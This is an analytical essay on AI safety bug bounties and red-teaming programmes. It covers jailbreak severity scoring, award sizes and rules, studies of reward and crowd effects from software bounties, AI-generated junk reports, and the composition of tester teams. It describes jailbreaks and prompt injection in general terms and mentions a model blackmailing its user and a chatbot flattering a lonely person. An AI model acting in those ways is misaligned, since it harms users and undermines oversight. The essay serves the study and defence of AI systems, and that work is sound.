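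Rating the severity of a jailbreak is harder still. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, together with a HackerOne programme for reporting those that work on Fable 5. The announcement doesn't mention payment. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works on
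- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could discover it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but today it would rate zero because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

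This scale is a sensible way to measure present danger. It is less suitable for deciding which reports are worth having, because a gap in the safeguards that yields nothing new today might yield something dangerous from next year's model. The scale also gives a technique that is already public the highest score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted tester has kept confidential can score zero. If Anthropic used the scale to set rewards, testers would earn less for keeping the same technique confidential.

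Companies also judge claims made outside bounties. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that Fable hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material from it. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders can't repeat that review without its usage records.

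### Are the awards too few and too small?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the companies' programmes are too narrow and unambitious. It notes that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six flaws, and that the average award over the previous three months was $250, the lowest that OpenAI pays. It also criticises OpenAI for requiring that an attack work half the time and for not explaining which reports it has accepted or rejected.

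OpenAI launched the public programme in March 2026, so the six awards took about three months. The post makes them look like the result of nearly a year because it gives the starting date as July 2025, which is when OpenAI opened the first biology bounty. A few days after the March launch, the technology news site DIGIT found two awards on the programme's page, averaging $500. If the other four were all for the minimum, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total by June.

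That is very little money, but security bounties also have low averages. OpenAI's security bounty had made 417 awards by March 2026, and the average for the latest three months was $590.95. The bounty opened in 2023 with a maximum of $20,000, and Fortune (2023) reported that most of its first rewards were between $200 and $300. Bounty hunters find many more minor flaws than serious ones, so averages tend to fall far below the advertised maximum.

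The gap between the maximum rewards for security and safety flaws is harder to excuse. Anamarija Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI introduced bonuses in November 2026 that can raise its top security payout to $172,000. The maximum base reward is still $100,000, and some of the bonus money is for well-documented reports. The public safety bounty started with a maximum of $7,500. Its $250 minimum would pay for two and a half hours of finding, reproducing and writing up a flaw at the GPT-4 testers' rate.

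The post overstates the reproducibility rule. OpenAI applies the 50% threshold only to attacks that hijack an agent through outside text. The post itself quotes OpenAI as accepting less reliable attacks with serious effects if the tester can show that the result wasn't "a one-off fluke". But the objection is sound where the threshold applies. An attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that encounter it. An attacker who can retry it 20 times against one target has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

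The complaint about secrecy is the strongest. OpenAI's announcement explains what qualifies, but it doesn't commit the company to publishing its decisions. Six awards could mean that the products are robust, that few people looked, or that OpenAI rejected most of the reports it received. According to the post, robust products are the most likely explanation. Nobody outside the company can check this without the number of reports and the reasons for rejection. Anthropic's account of its 2025 contest is much more informative, since it gives the number of entrants, their hours, the payments and why some successful entrants fell short of the universal standard.

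The post also criticised the biology bounty for covering only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, lasting only about three months, and admitting only experienced applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The permanent programme that OpenAI announced in July removed the time limit and added GPT-5.6, but entrants must still apply and sign the agreement.

### What the rules leave out

Bounties work best for flaws that a tester can demonstrate in one session and a company can verify by repeating the steps. Many harms to users don't fit this description.

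Some harms build up slowly. For example, a chatbot might flatter a lonely person for months until they stop seeing their friends. No single message has to break a rule, and a tester can't reproduce months of conversation for the team that reviews reports. OpenAI also asks for a discrete fix when a tester reports an unlisted flaw, and there may be none to recommend. This requirement could exclude many deeper weaknesses of AI models that nobody yet knows how to fix.

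Bias is hard to show with a single example, because a model that rejects one woman's job application hasn't necessarily treated her unfairly. The evidence is a difference in rates, found by comparing the model's decisions on hundreds of similar applications from men and women. Roya Pakzad made a similar comparison of GPT-4's errors in English and Farsi. OpenAI paid for that work by the hour, and it matches none of the categories listed in OpenAI's or Google's public programme.

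Rare failures that a tester would hardly ever see can still affect many people. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, it gives 100 dangerous answers daily. A bounty hunter would need about 10,000 conversations to see the failure once, and as many again to show that it wasn't a fluke. The company can search its own records much more easily, but someone first has to think of looking for the problem.

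The hardest flaws for a bounty to cover are those that nobody has thought to name. Before outside testers noticed GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, a company would have had no obvious reason to list that behaviour in a bounty. OpenAI's and Google's rules allow rewards for unlisted problems, but a tester has to do the work before learning whether it qualifies, so looking for listed flaws is less risky. The forum post suggests adding some harms that companies can already describe, such as a model trying to blackmail its user. That would help, but new models will always have some flaws that the list doesn't yet include.

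### The companies' case for narrow rules

Narrow rules make it easier for a company to judge reports consistently. If the task is to get a model to answer five fixed questions with one prompt, entrants know what to do, and two judges will usually agree on whether they have done it. A reward for "anything harmful" would lead to arguments over whether an answer was harmful, whether the tester had provoked it unfairly and how much to pay for it. Narrow rules can also direct effort to a serious danger. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an attack that works on many questions is the most likely to enable real harm.

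Open programmes also attract worthless reports, and AI has made these much easier to write. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, split its security bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Craig Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports of false or theoretical flaws, and requires a working demonstration with every submission. If a company receives 1,000 reports, of which ten are valid, and spends half an hour on each, it uses 500 hours of staff time to find those ten. Anthropic cited timely feedback to entrants as a related reason for keeping its early bounties invite-only.

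Another reason to choose entrants carefully is that an open biology contest would invite strangers to try to extract information about weapons. According to the forum post, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty because they are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". That is a fair reason not to promise a quick repair but a weaker reason not to pay, since the company still benefits from knowing that a dangerous jailbreak exists.

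These arguments justify strict standards of evidence and some control over who enters, but not a refusal to publish anonymised examples of rejected reports or set a price for partial results. The forum post also proposes a trial environment, free of sensitive information, where newcomers could show enough skill to join a private programme. It suggests that an AI system could do some of the grading to save staff time. Given the errors in Anthropic's contest, entrants would probably still need a way to appeal to a person.

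## Do larger rewards and larger crowds turn up more serious flaws?

Critics of AI bounties want larger rewards and more participants. AI companies have published too little to show whether either change would uncover more serious flaws in their models. Bounties for ordinary software are older and much bigger. Researchers have measured what happened when one of them raised its rewards, and how results vary with the number of participants.

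### Google's pay rise

Google's main bounty rewards outsiders who report security bugs in its websites and apps. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, after hardly changing its rates since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after. The records cover 957 bugs reported by 487 people, excluding duplicates and reports that Google's reviewers didn't class as vulnerabilities.

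Google received 35.4 bugs a month before it raised rewards in July 2024 and 48.3 afterwards, an increase of 37%. The number might have been climbing anyway, so the researchers fitted one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after, and looked for a sudden jump between them. Their best estimate was a jump of 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump. Hard bugs can take months to find, so the effect could be gradual, but the slope of the trend didn't change significantly either. The researchers also tested whether two separate lines fit the data better than one, and that test did detect a break in July.

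The results are clearer for valuable bugs. Google's reviewers rate each bug by tier (the importance of the product) and severity (the damage an attack could do), and mark exceptionally good reports as high merit. For each group, Wang and colleagues calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. If pay doubles and findings rise by 50%, the elasticity is 0.5.

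| Bugs | Extra bugs per month | p-value for a jump in July 2024 | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.94 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier | 3.00 | 0.028 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 3.17 | 0.067 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 5.45 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

High-merit reports, for example, rose 211%, from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, while Google's average payment for one rose 157%, from $5,064 to $13,017. The percentage increase in reports was therefore 1.34 times the increase in pay (211 ÷ 157). The interval around that ratio includes values well below 1, so it isn't certain that these reports grew faster than the pay. Only the top tier shows a statistically significant jump (p < 0.05).

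The estimate for the top tier is large partly because such bugs had been so rare. Judging by the change in their share of all bugs, Google went from receiving about one every three months to slightly more than three a month. The interval is very wide because the baseline rests on only a handful of bugs.

High-severity bugs seem to respond less to higher pay than the other two valuable groups, but they increased by more in absolute terms. They started from a higher base of 9.88 a month, and the average payment for them more than tripled. Bug hunters can choose to attack a top-tier product or spend another day improving a report, but they have less control over severity, which depends largely on which bugs exist. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters were already finding most of the easy bugs and had room to find more hard ones. That explanation fits the results for the top tier and for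 high merit better than it fits the weak response for high severity.

Some of the increase may come from labelling. Before July 2024, Google's reward table had no column called "Tier 0", its current name for the top tier. Merit is also a matter of judgement. If reviewers used either label more readily after the pay rise, the counts would have gone up even if the reports had not changed.

Two other Google bounties, for abuse and for open-source software, kept their old rates, so they serve as a comparison. Neither the total number of bugs nor the number of valuable ones rose significantly there, which strengthens the case that higher pay caused the increase in the main programme. But the average payment per bug still rose by 76% in those two programmes. The elasticities are therefore rough, because they depend on average pay, which can change that much even when rates don't.

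Google also complicated the comparison by opening a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024. The main results include both programmes. When the researchers removed the cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the original programme, the total no longer rose, though top-tier and high-merit reports still did. Publicity for the cloud bounty may have added to the total. A large grant that Google offered its best hunters in December may also have drawn them away from the original programme.

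All six authors list an affiliation with Google Research, and three also list a university. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* thanks one of them, Krzysztof Kotowicz, so at least one author seems close to the programme. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without Google's records. But the paper reports the insignificant jump in the total and the result without cloud bugs, both of which authors who wanted to flatter the programme could have left out.

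### Who found the extra bugs

After Google raised its rewards, the number of people sending it their first report each month stayed about the same, and most of these newcomers never found a valid bug. But a small group of them found far more in their first six months than earlier recruits had. None of the most productive newcomers had moved over from another Google bounty program.

People who had taken part before the rise also contributed more of the top-tier and high-merit bugs than before. They seem to have changed targets. The share of bugs in the middle tier, which covers Google's ordinary products, fell by about half. Growth in the total alone would have cut that share by only 27%, so Google was also receiving fewer of these bugs.

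Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing hunters into professionals and people who come across a bug while using a Google product. The second group needs enough money to make a report worth writing, but more money won't help them come across more bugs. Professionals choose where to spend their working hours, so they respond to pay. The records don't show what the productive newcomers did before. If Google drew them away from other companies' bounty programs, those companies lost some of what Google gained, and an industry that raised all its rewards together would gain less than Google did alone.

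Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Omer Akgul and colleagues in which rewards were among hunters' most important motives. They also cite an experiment by Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues (2015) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. Higher bonuses improved the work when people believed that extra effort would improve the result. If testers think breaking a model is mostly luck, a bigger prize may attract more attempts without making anyone work harder.

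### What each extra report cost

To judge whether the extra reports were worth buying, a company needs to know what each one cost, which an elasticity doesn't show. Google's monthly spending on high-merit reports rose from about $7,600 (1.50 reports × $5,064) to about $60,800 (4.67 × $13,017). It received 3.17 more reports a month for an extra $53,200, or about $16,800 per extra report. That is higher than the average payment of $13,017 because Google also paid the new rate for reports it would have received at the old one.

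The same calculation for high-severity bugs gives a cost of about $17,100 for each extra bug. Their elasticity is less than a fifth of that of high-merit reports, but the extra bugs cost nearly the same because Google had been paying much less for them. Extra bugs can therefore be reasonably priced even when elasticity is low. The costs for the two groups can't be added together, because one bug can belong to both.

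These figures assume that the pay rise caused the whole increase. If it caused only half the increase in high-merit reports, each extra report cost about $28,500. The figures also exclude the time Google's staff spent checking reports. Wang and colleagues don't know how many of the bugs Google's own engineers would have found later. For those bugs, Google's payments bought only an earlier warning.

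At the $100 an hour that GPT-4's testers received, $16,800 would buy 168 hours of work. No one knows whether a hired expert would find one exceptional flaw in that time, either in software or in AI models. The bounty has the advantage that the company pays only after seeing the flaw.

### What a larger crowd adds

Google's crowd didn't grow much after the pay rise, so its experience is weak evidence about the effect of crowd size. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) compared 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. They found that the number of bugs grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10. A programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.14 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many had about 12.6 times as many.

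This seems to mean that a crowd finds slightly more bugs per person as it grows. Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each newcomer brings different skills and habits of mind, which uncover bugs other people have missed. But the comparison is between programmes, and a company with a lot of faulty software and generous rewards will both attract more hunters and have more bugs to find. The researchers worked from public records of rewards, so they could presumably count only hunters who had found something. The exponent may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of inviting another thousand people, most of whom would find nothing. The researchers also counted every rewarded bug equally, however serious.

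The study is more informative about why hunters leave a programme. Later bugs tend to pay more, so a hunter's total earnings from *k* bugs in one programme grow as *k* to the power 1.40. But the chance of finding that many falls as *k* to the power −1.85. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore falls as *k* to the power −0.45, and at the tenth bug it is only about 35% of what it was at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly, as *k* to the power 0.19. A hunter who has already searched one company's software thoroughly therefore does better to move to another's. These calculations leave out the hunter's time, which the researchers couldn't measure.

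The hunters do seem to have moved to newer programmes. Across the 35 programmes, discoveries fell off after launch roughly as time to the power −0.4, so the tenth week brought about 40% as many as the first. Twitter's rate, however, stayed almost constant. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. The oldest programmes lost the least, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most. In the fullest version of the analysis, the estimated loss disappears for programmes that are about 16 months old. Perhaps the hunters still there by then were regulars with little interest in moving.

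Larger crowds also produce more duplicates. Suppose, for illustration, that each hunter has a 10% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 0.1% chance of finding a hard one. Ten hunters have a 65% chance of finding the easy flaw and will send in one report of it on average. With 50 hunters, someone will almost certainly find it, but the company will get five reports on average, about four of them redundant. Going from ten hunters to 50 raises the chance of finding the hard flaw from 1% to 5%. The extra 40 hunters are useful mainly for the hard flaw, but most of their reports will be about the easy one. Neither study reports the number of duplicates, because both counted only bugs that survived triage. Wang and colleagues do mention that most reports to Google led to no bug.

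### AI-generated reports

Both studies describe people searching by hand or with the tools of 2024 and earlier. Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main analysis before AI tools became popular with bug hunters. Those tools have since made it much easier to search for bugs, and easier still to write reports of nonexistent ones.

The database company Turso retired its bounty in May 2026. In a statement that IT Brew quoted, Turso estimated that a worthless report took its sender perhaps a minute and took the company hours to deal with. At one report a minute, someone sending AI-written reports would make $150 an hour if 1% of them earned $250 each. A higher reward makes sending junk more profitable, and Google's elasticities wouldn't capture the time spent checking it, because they are based on confirmed bugs.

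Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, reported that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false alarms or low-quality AI output. The curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool, had already suspended its paid bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that HackerOne paused that program because reports, both valid and invalid, were arriving faster than recipients could sort them and fix the flaws.

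Google paused part of its open-source bounty on 1 October. It attributed the pause to automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. In March, Google had already begun to demand stronger proof for some reports and dropped rewards for some minor flaws, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. Some of the reports described imaginary ways to trigger a bug, and others described real coding mistakes in parts of a program that no attacker could reach.

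Other programmes stayed open but limited what each person could send. Apple capped the number of reports per researcher in August, according to Mitchell's *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs* (2026), which retells a Financial Times story. GitHub (2026) now lets people without a track record send up to four reports while they establish one. It also cut the rewards in its public programme, starting on 27 July. A critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the private one. One critical finding or seven minor ones are enough to qualify for the private programme.

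GitHub's design fits the evidence from Google, where a few productive people accounted for much of the gain. It goes against the advice of Maillart and colleagues, who wanted companies to focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping proven ones. GitHub still lets beginners take part, but its public programme is now less rewarding for anyone who finds a serious flaw on a first attempt.

Google has changed its rewards for Chrome browser bugs twice in 2026. In the spring it cut the base reward for memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, to $500. Some rewards fell to a tenth of what they had been, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. At the same time Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and gave priority to flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. In October it partially reversed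 the Chrome cuts (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*), raising the base reward to $2,000 and offering up to $20,000 for more serious bugs (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Google may have found that it had cut too far, but the effects of the two changes will be hard to judge because they came within six months of each other and AI tools were improving throughout.

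AI-assisted hunting can also find real flaws. In October, Google paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome, which XBOW's researchers built in six days with an OpenAI model, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026). Google's own PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web apps. A company has less reason to pay outsiders for a type of flaw that its own tools can find so cheaply. It makes sense to move the money towards flaws the tools miss, as Google did with Android.

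### How far this applies to AI models

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one flaw. Google can treat two reports as one bug when both lead to the same underlying fault, but a jailbreak usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Suppose a tester finds a role-play that gets a model to answer ten forbidden questions, and five rewordings work equally well. That could count as one flaw, six (one per wording) or 60 (one per wording and question). If a company raised its rewards and testers responded by submitting each rewording separately, the measured elasticity would be high even though they had found nothing new. Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids much of this problem, but it produces so few successes that there is little to measure.

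When OpenAI doubled its main biology reward, an elasticity of 1.34 would have implied 134% more universal jailbreaks, and one of 0.24 would have implied 24% more. OpenAI hasn't published how many were found at the old reward, so neither percentage can be converted into a number of jailbreaks. If none were found, a percentage increase would still give zero. All four successes in Anthropic's 2025 contest came after Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, which is consistent with money helping. But entrants had also had more time by then to learn how the safeguards behaved, and the contest had no unpaid group for comparison, so the two effects can't be separated.

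Chance also matters more in attacks on AI models than in attacks on software. Many software bugs work every time an attacker follows the right steps, while the same prompt may get past a model's safeguards on one attempt and fail on the next ten. This gives large crowds an advantage that the software studies don't measure. If a model fails once in every 10,000 tries at some kind of request, one tester who makes 100 tries will probably never see the failure, but 1,000 such testers will see it about ten times. Each tester who sees it will have a single transcript that they can't reproduce, and most bounties would reject it. To notice the pattern, a company would have to pool the transcripts, including those that testers didn't think worth submitting.

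Repairs also work differently in software and in AI models. A fixed software bug is usually gone, so hunters slowly use up the supply. Top-tier and high-merit reports to Google tapered off later in 2025, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining bugs may have been harder to find. Retraining a model may block the reported prompt but leave similar prompts working, or open a new weakness elsewhere. Flaws may therefore stay plentiful, and a higher reward could keep drawing in reports for longer than it would in software. But each report would improve safety less, since the company might pay repeatedly for the same underlying weakness.

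Software bug hunters are most active just after a programme opens, and the same is probably true of people who test AI models. Each new model gives testers something fresh to attack, so a bounty tied to new models should hold their interest better than one that stays on the same model for a year. For the same reason, rival AI companies that open bounties in the same month may be competing for the same testers.

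AI companies can weed out some worthless reports more easily than software companies can. When a bounty asks for one prompt that answers a fixed list of questions, the company can run the prompt and have a machine grade the answers, as Anthropic did. Checking an AI-written fake then takes a little computing time instead of hours of an engineer's work. A person still has to read reports of harms that aren't on a list, so a large number of worthless ones would put pressure on companies to narrow their rules further.

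Google has the best records, but it is unlikely to provide better price data for jailbreaks. Its AI bounty pays nothing for jailbreaks or alignment problems and directs reports of them to the feedback forms inside its products, according to OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

After Google raised its rewards, hunters found more bugs in the products for which it paid most and fewer in ordinary ones, even though it had raised pay for those too. This shift in attention is the part of Google's experience most likely to recur with AI models, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts flaws. An AI tester may face a similar choice between a $50,000 prize for a biology jailbreak and an unpaid study of bias in hiring advice. Raising the prize would probably draw more skilled people to biology, some of them from work on other harms.

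## How does the mix of testers change what is found?

A company can also change what testers look for by hiring different people. A chemist and a human rights researcher given the same model and fee will ask it different questions. The team that tested GPT-4 is a well-documented example, because many of its members later described what they tried.

### The GPT-4 team

OpenAI began recruiting the team in August 2022. The team had more than 50 members, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists 13 main fields of expertise among them, including chemistry, nuclear risks, law, education and healthcare. Murgia named 14 members. Nine worked in the US, and a tenth was listed under both the US and Iran. Two worked in Spain, one in the UK and one in Kenya. The Kenyan, Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo, was the only African tester on the team.

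The testers' findings closely followed their backgrounds. Andrew White, the chemist, got the model to suggest a possible nerve agent. Roya Pakzad tested in Farsi as well as English and noticed that the model invented more facts in Farsi. She also checked for religious prejudice, particularly about head coverings, and found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions. Gollo asked about particular groups of people, got prejudiced answers, and said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a community college, tested for harm to students' learning.

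Some of these tests found that the model behaved well. Maarten Sap, a queer researcher who studies toxic language, tried hard to make GPT-4 recommend conversion therapy. The model pushed back even when Sap pretended to be religious or from the American South.

Testers' findings matched their backgrounds partly because OpenAI chose people to cover particular fields. Other people might also have found the same flaws. An American tester could have asked Gollo's questions and perhaps noticed the same prejudice. But a tester who can't read Farsi would almost certainly miss a made-up name in a Farsi answer. Language is the hardest of these barriers to overcome, because being thorough doesn't help a tester who can't read the answer.

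OpenAI acknowledged that the red team's members typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that many had advanced degrees or long experience in industry. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted some risks and how they tested the model's politics and values. It also said that its way of recruiting testers probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

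### Who tested the later models

The team for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, was larger and more varied. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked from early March to late June 2024, and a later version of the card names them.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the range of voices and accents in the testers' recordings also helped OpenAI build tests of how well the model served different speakers. A team with one accent could have noticed the need for such tests but couldn't have supplied such varied recordings.

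Together the testers spoke 45 languages, but they may not have tested the model in every one, and the card doesn't list the hours spent on each. Only ten people took part in the first of the four phases, when the model was at its earliest stage. Thirty took part in the second and 65 in each of the last two. Ten people are unlikely to have spoken 45 languages, so most of the linguistic variety probably came after OpenAI had made its first round of changes.

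The card also lists 26 fields in which testers reported expertise. OpenAI had named the same 26 fields, in the same order, in its 2023 call for members of its Red Teaming Network, so testers presumably picked from that list. If so, the card shows how well the team covered the fields OpenAI had already thought of, but would not show expertise in other fields, such as agriculture.

Covering every field is also much easier than covering every field in every language. Twenty-six fields and 45 languages make 1,170 combinations. If each of 100 testers knew two fields and three languages, they could cover at most 600 combinations, or about half. The real figure would be much lower, because most testers would share English and many would share a field. A safeguard that stops dangerous chemistry questions in English might fail in Hausa, and only someone who knows both chemistry and Hausa, or two people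 working together, could check.

Later disclosures give more detail on the amount and depth of testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, quoted by CyberScoop, reports over 400 external testers and experts and more than 9,000 hours of work, an average of about 22 hours each. Their priorities included violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) and biological weapons. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes red teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

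OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of work by four private organisations that used both people and automated tools. Its section on this work details what the organisations could see of the safeguards, but does not give the human testers' countries, languages or fields of expertise.

OpenAI has some reason for this change of emphasis. A tester's skill and access matter more than nationality for preventing cyberattacks, because an attack does the same damage whoever finds the jailbreak. But hundreds of millions of people use these models for advice in languages other than English, and outsiders can't tell from testing hours and organisations alone whether anyone tested that advice.

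### How companies choose testers, and whom the rules exclude

OpenAI's open call for its Red Teaming Network closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI looked for people with expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It also favoured people from varied countries and traditionally underrepresented groups. It didn't require technical ability or experience with AI.

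Anyone could apply, but OpenAI selected the members and then decided whom to invite to each project based on the "right fit". Outsiders who read that the network is large and varied therefore can't tell how varied the group that tested a particular model was.

Most of the criteria are sensible, but each excludes or discourages somebody:

- **Expertise.** OpenAI's definition of an expert includes people with relevant lived experience. A doctorate is easier to check, however, and OpenAI's choice of people with prior research or experience gave the GPT-4 team a heavy tilt towards the highly educated. Someone who has been a victim of online fraud may know more about how it works than many applicants with publications, but has less to put on a form.
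- **Conflicts of interest.** This rule presumably excludes employees of rival AI companies, who are among the people with most practice at breaking models. OpenAI's call doesn't define a conflict. A strict reading would also exclude many academics, since Ahmad and colleagues note that testers often have research interests or other stakes in the field.
- **Passion for AI safety.** People who think the companies have the wrong idea of safety may not apply, and they are the people most likely to test for something the company hasn't considered.
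- **More than one language.** This widens coverage, but it counts against the many British and American specialists who speak only English.

Private bounties narrow the field further by using vetted lists. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their affiliation and experience. That is reasonable when the work involves weapons, but it favours people who belong to an institution. The Melbourne lawyer who became the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform might have struggled to get into a security programme that used a similar form.

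Inviting the same testers back excludes newcomers. In 2023, OpenAI promised to emphasise "new perspectives" in later projects, but in the GPT-5.6 card it stresses the value of returning to organisations that already know its policies and safeguards. Experienced attackers are better at testing a known safeguard, while new people are more likely to notice that a safeguard is missing.

### Calculating what another tester adds

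A simple formula shows when variety is worth more than extra skill in one field. If tester *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of finding a particular flaw, and the testers' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Multiplying together each tester's chance of missing a flaw gives the chance that everyone misses it. A tester with no chance of finding the flaw multiplies that product by 1, so hiring more such testers doesn't make the flaw more likely to be found.

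Suppose a model has two flaws. It gives dangerous chemistry advice, and it fails in another language. A chemist has a 0.6 chance of finding the chemistry flaw and a 0.05 chance of finding the language flaw. A linguist has no chance of finding the chemistry flaw and a 0.5 chance of finding the language flaw. These numbers are invented. A company that can afford two testers could hire two chemists, two linguists, or one of each.

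| Team | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B | Expected flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chemists | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| One chemist and one linguist | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Two linguists | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The mixed pair does best, even though the linguist alone finds fewer flaws on average than the chemist (0.5 against 0.65). A second chemist helps with flaw A only in the 40% of cases where the first fails, and then succeeds 60% of the time, which adds 0.24. Flaw B adds about 0.05, for a total gain of 0.29. Adding the linguist instead gains 0.475.

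The second chemist can be the better choice, for example if flaw A is much more serious than flaw B. If the company counts A as *w* times as bad as B, the second chemist is worth 0.24*w* + 0.0475 and the linguist is worth 0.475, so the chemist is worth more when *w* is greater than about 1.8. Most people would rate a recipe for a nerve agent as at least twice as bad as some invented names in Farsi, so a company that hires more chemists may be choosing correctly.

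The second chemist also adds more than the linguist if the model has two flaws like A for each one like B, because the extra chance of 0.24 then counts twice. The same is true if the linguist has less than about a 30% chance of finding B.

The company has to guess all of these quantities before testing starts. It can estimate the danger of a chemistry flaw because it has thought about chemistry, but it is likely to put the value of finding an unfamiliar flaw near zero, which makes hiring another chemist look like the best choice. A company that wants to find flaws it didn't expect therefore has to set aside some places for testers whose value it can't calculate in advance.

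The formula also overstates how useful similar testers are, because their chances of finding a flaw are rarely independent. Suppose half of all flaws like A are obvious to any chemist, and each chemist has only a 0.2 chance of finding any of the others. The average chance is still 0.6, but two chemists will now find 68% of such flaws instead of 84%, because they both find the obvious ones and usually both miss the rest. People who trained in the same departments and learned the same jailbreaks probably overlap in this way. A firm that returns for every launch probably has the same problem, since it may well overlook the same flaws each time.

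### Evidence on expertise, language and background

The GPT-4 testers' accounts fit this reasoning, but they can't show how much each characteristic mattered. Pakzad speaks Farsi and is a human rights researcher. Sap has personal reasons to care about conversion therapy and studies toxic language for a living. To separate the effects, an experiment would have to give the same model, hours and instructions to Farsi speakers with and without training in human rights, and to human rights researchers with and without Farsi. The Korean exercise that paid $38 came closer to isolating personal experience, because it asked people to test for stereotypes they had met in their own lives. But without a group that tested for stereotypes aimed at other people, such an exercise can't show that experience made anyone a better tester.

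The evidence is clearer on what existing teams lack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research showing that most testing is still limited to English, and a finding that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. These are the gaps outsiders could fill most easily. A company that instead hires security specialists who resemble its own staff gets more hours of testing but few new ideas.

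Majumdar and colleagues recommend teams that combine several professions. Technical staff would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts would look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in particular fields would assess the model's possible real-world effects. Majumdar and colleagues base this on the history of red teaming in the armed forces and computer security, where a red team's job included questioning the plan itself. They don't compare mixed teams with uniform ones.

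A large crowd of testers doesn't necessarily test a wide range of harms. Some of Anthropic's early crowdworkers, for example, kept returning to easy topics. Under the coverage formula, thousands of attempts at one kind of harm don't help reveal another kind that nobody tries.

Feffer and colleagues found a similar pattern at the 2023 DEF CON event, which Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then. Anyone at the conference could take part, which brought in people whom no company would have selected. But each had limited time and could reach the models only through a standard interface. The short time limit pushed this varied group towards the same few tests, on risks where success came quickly.

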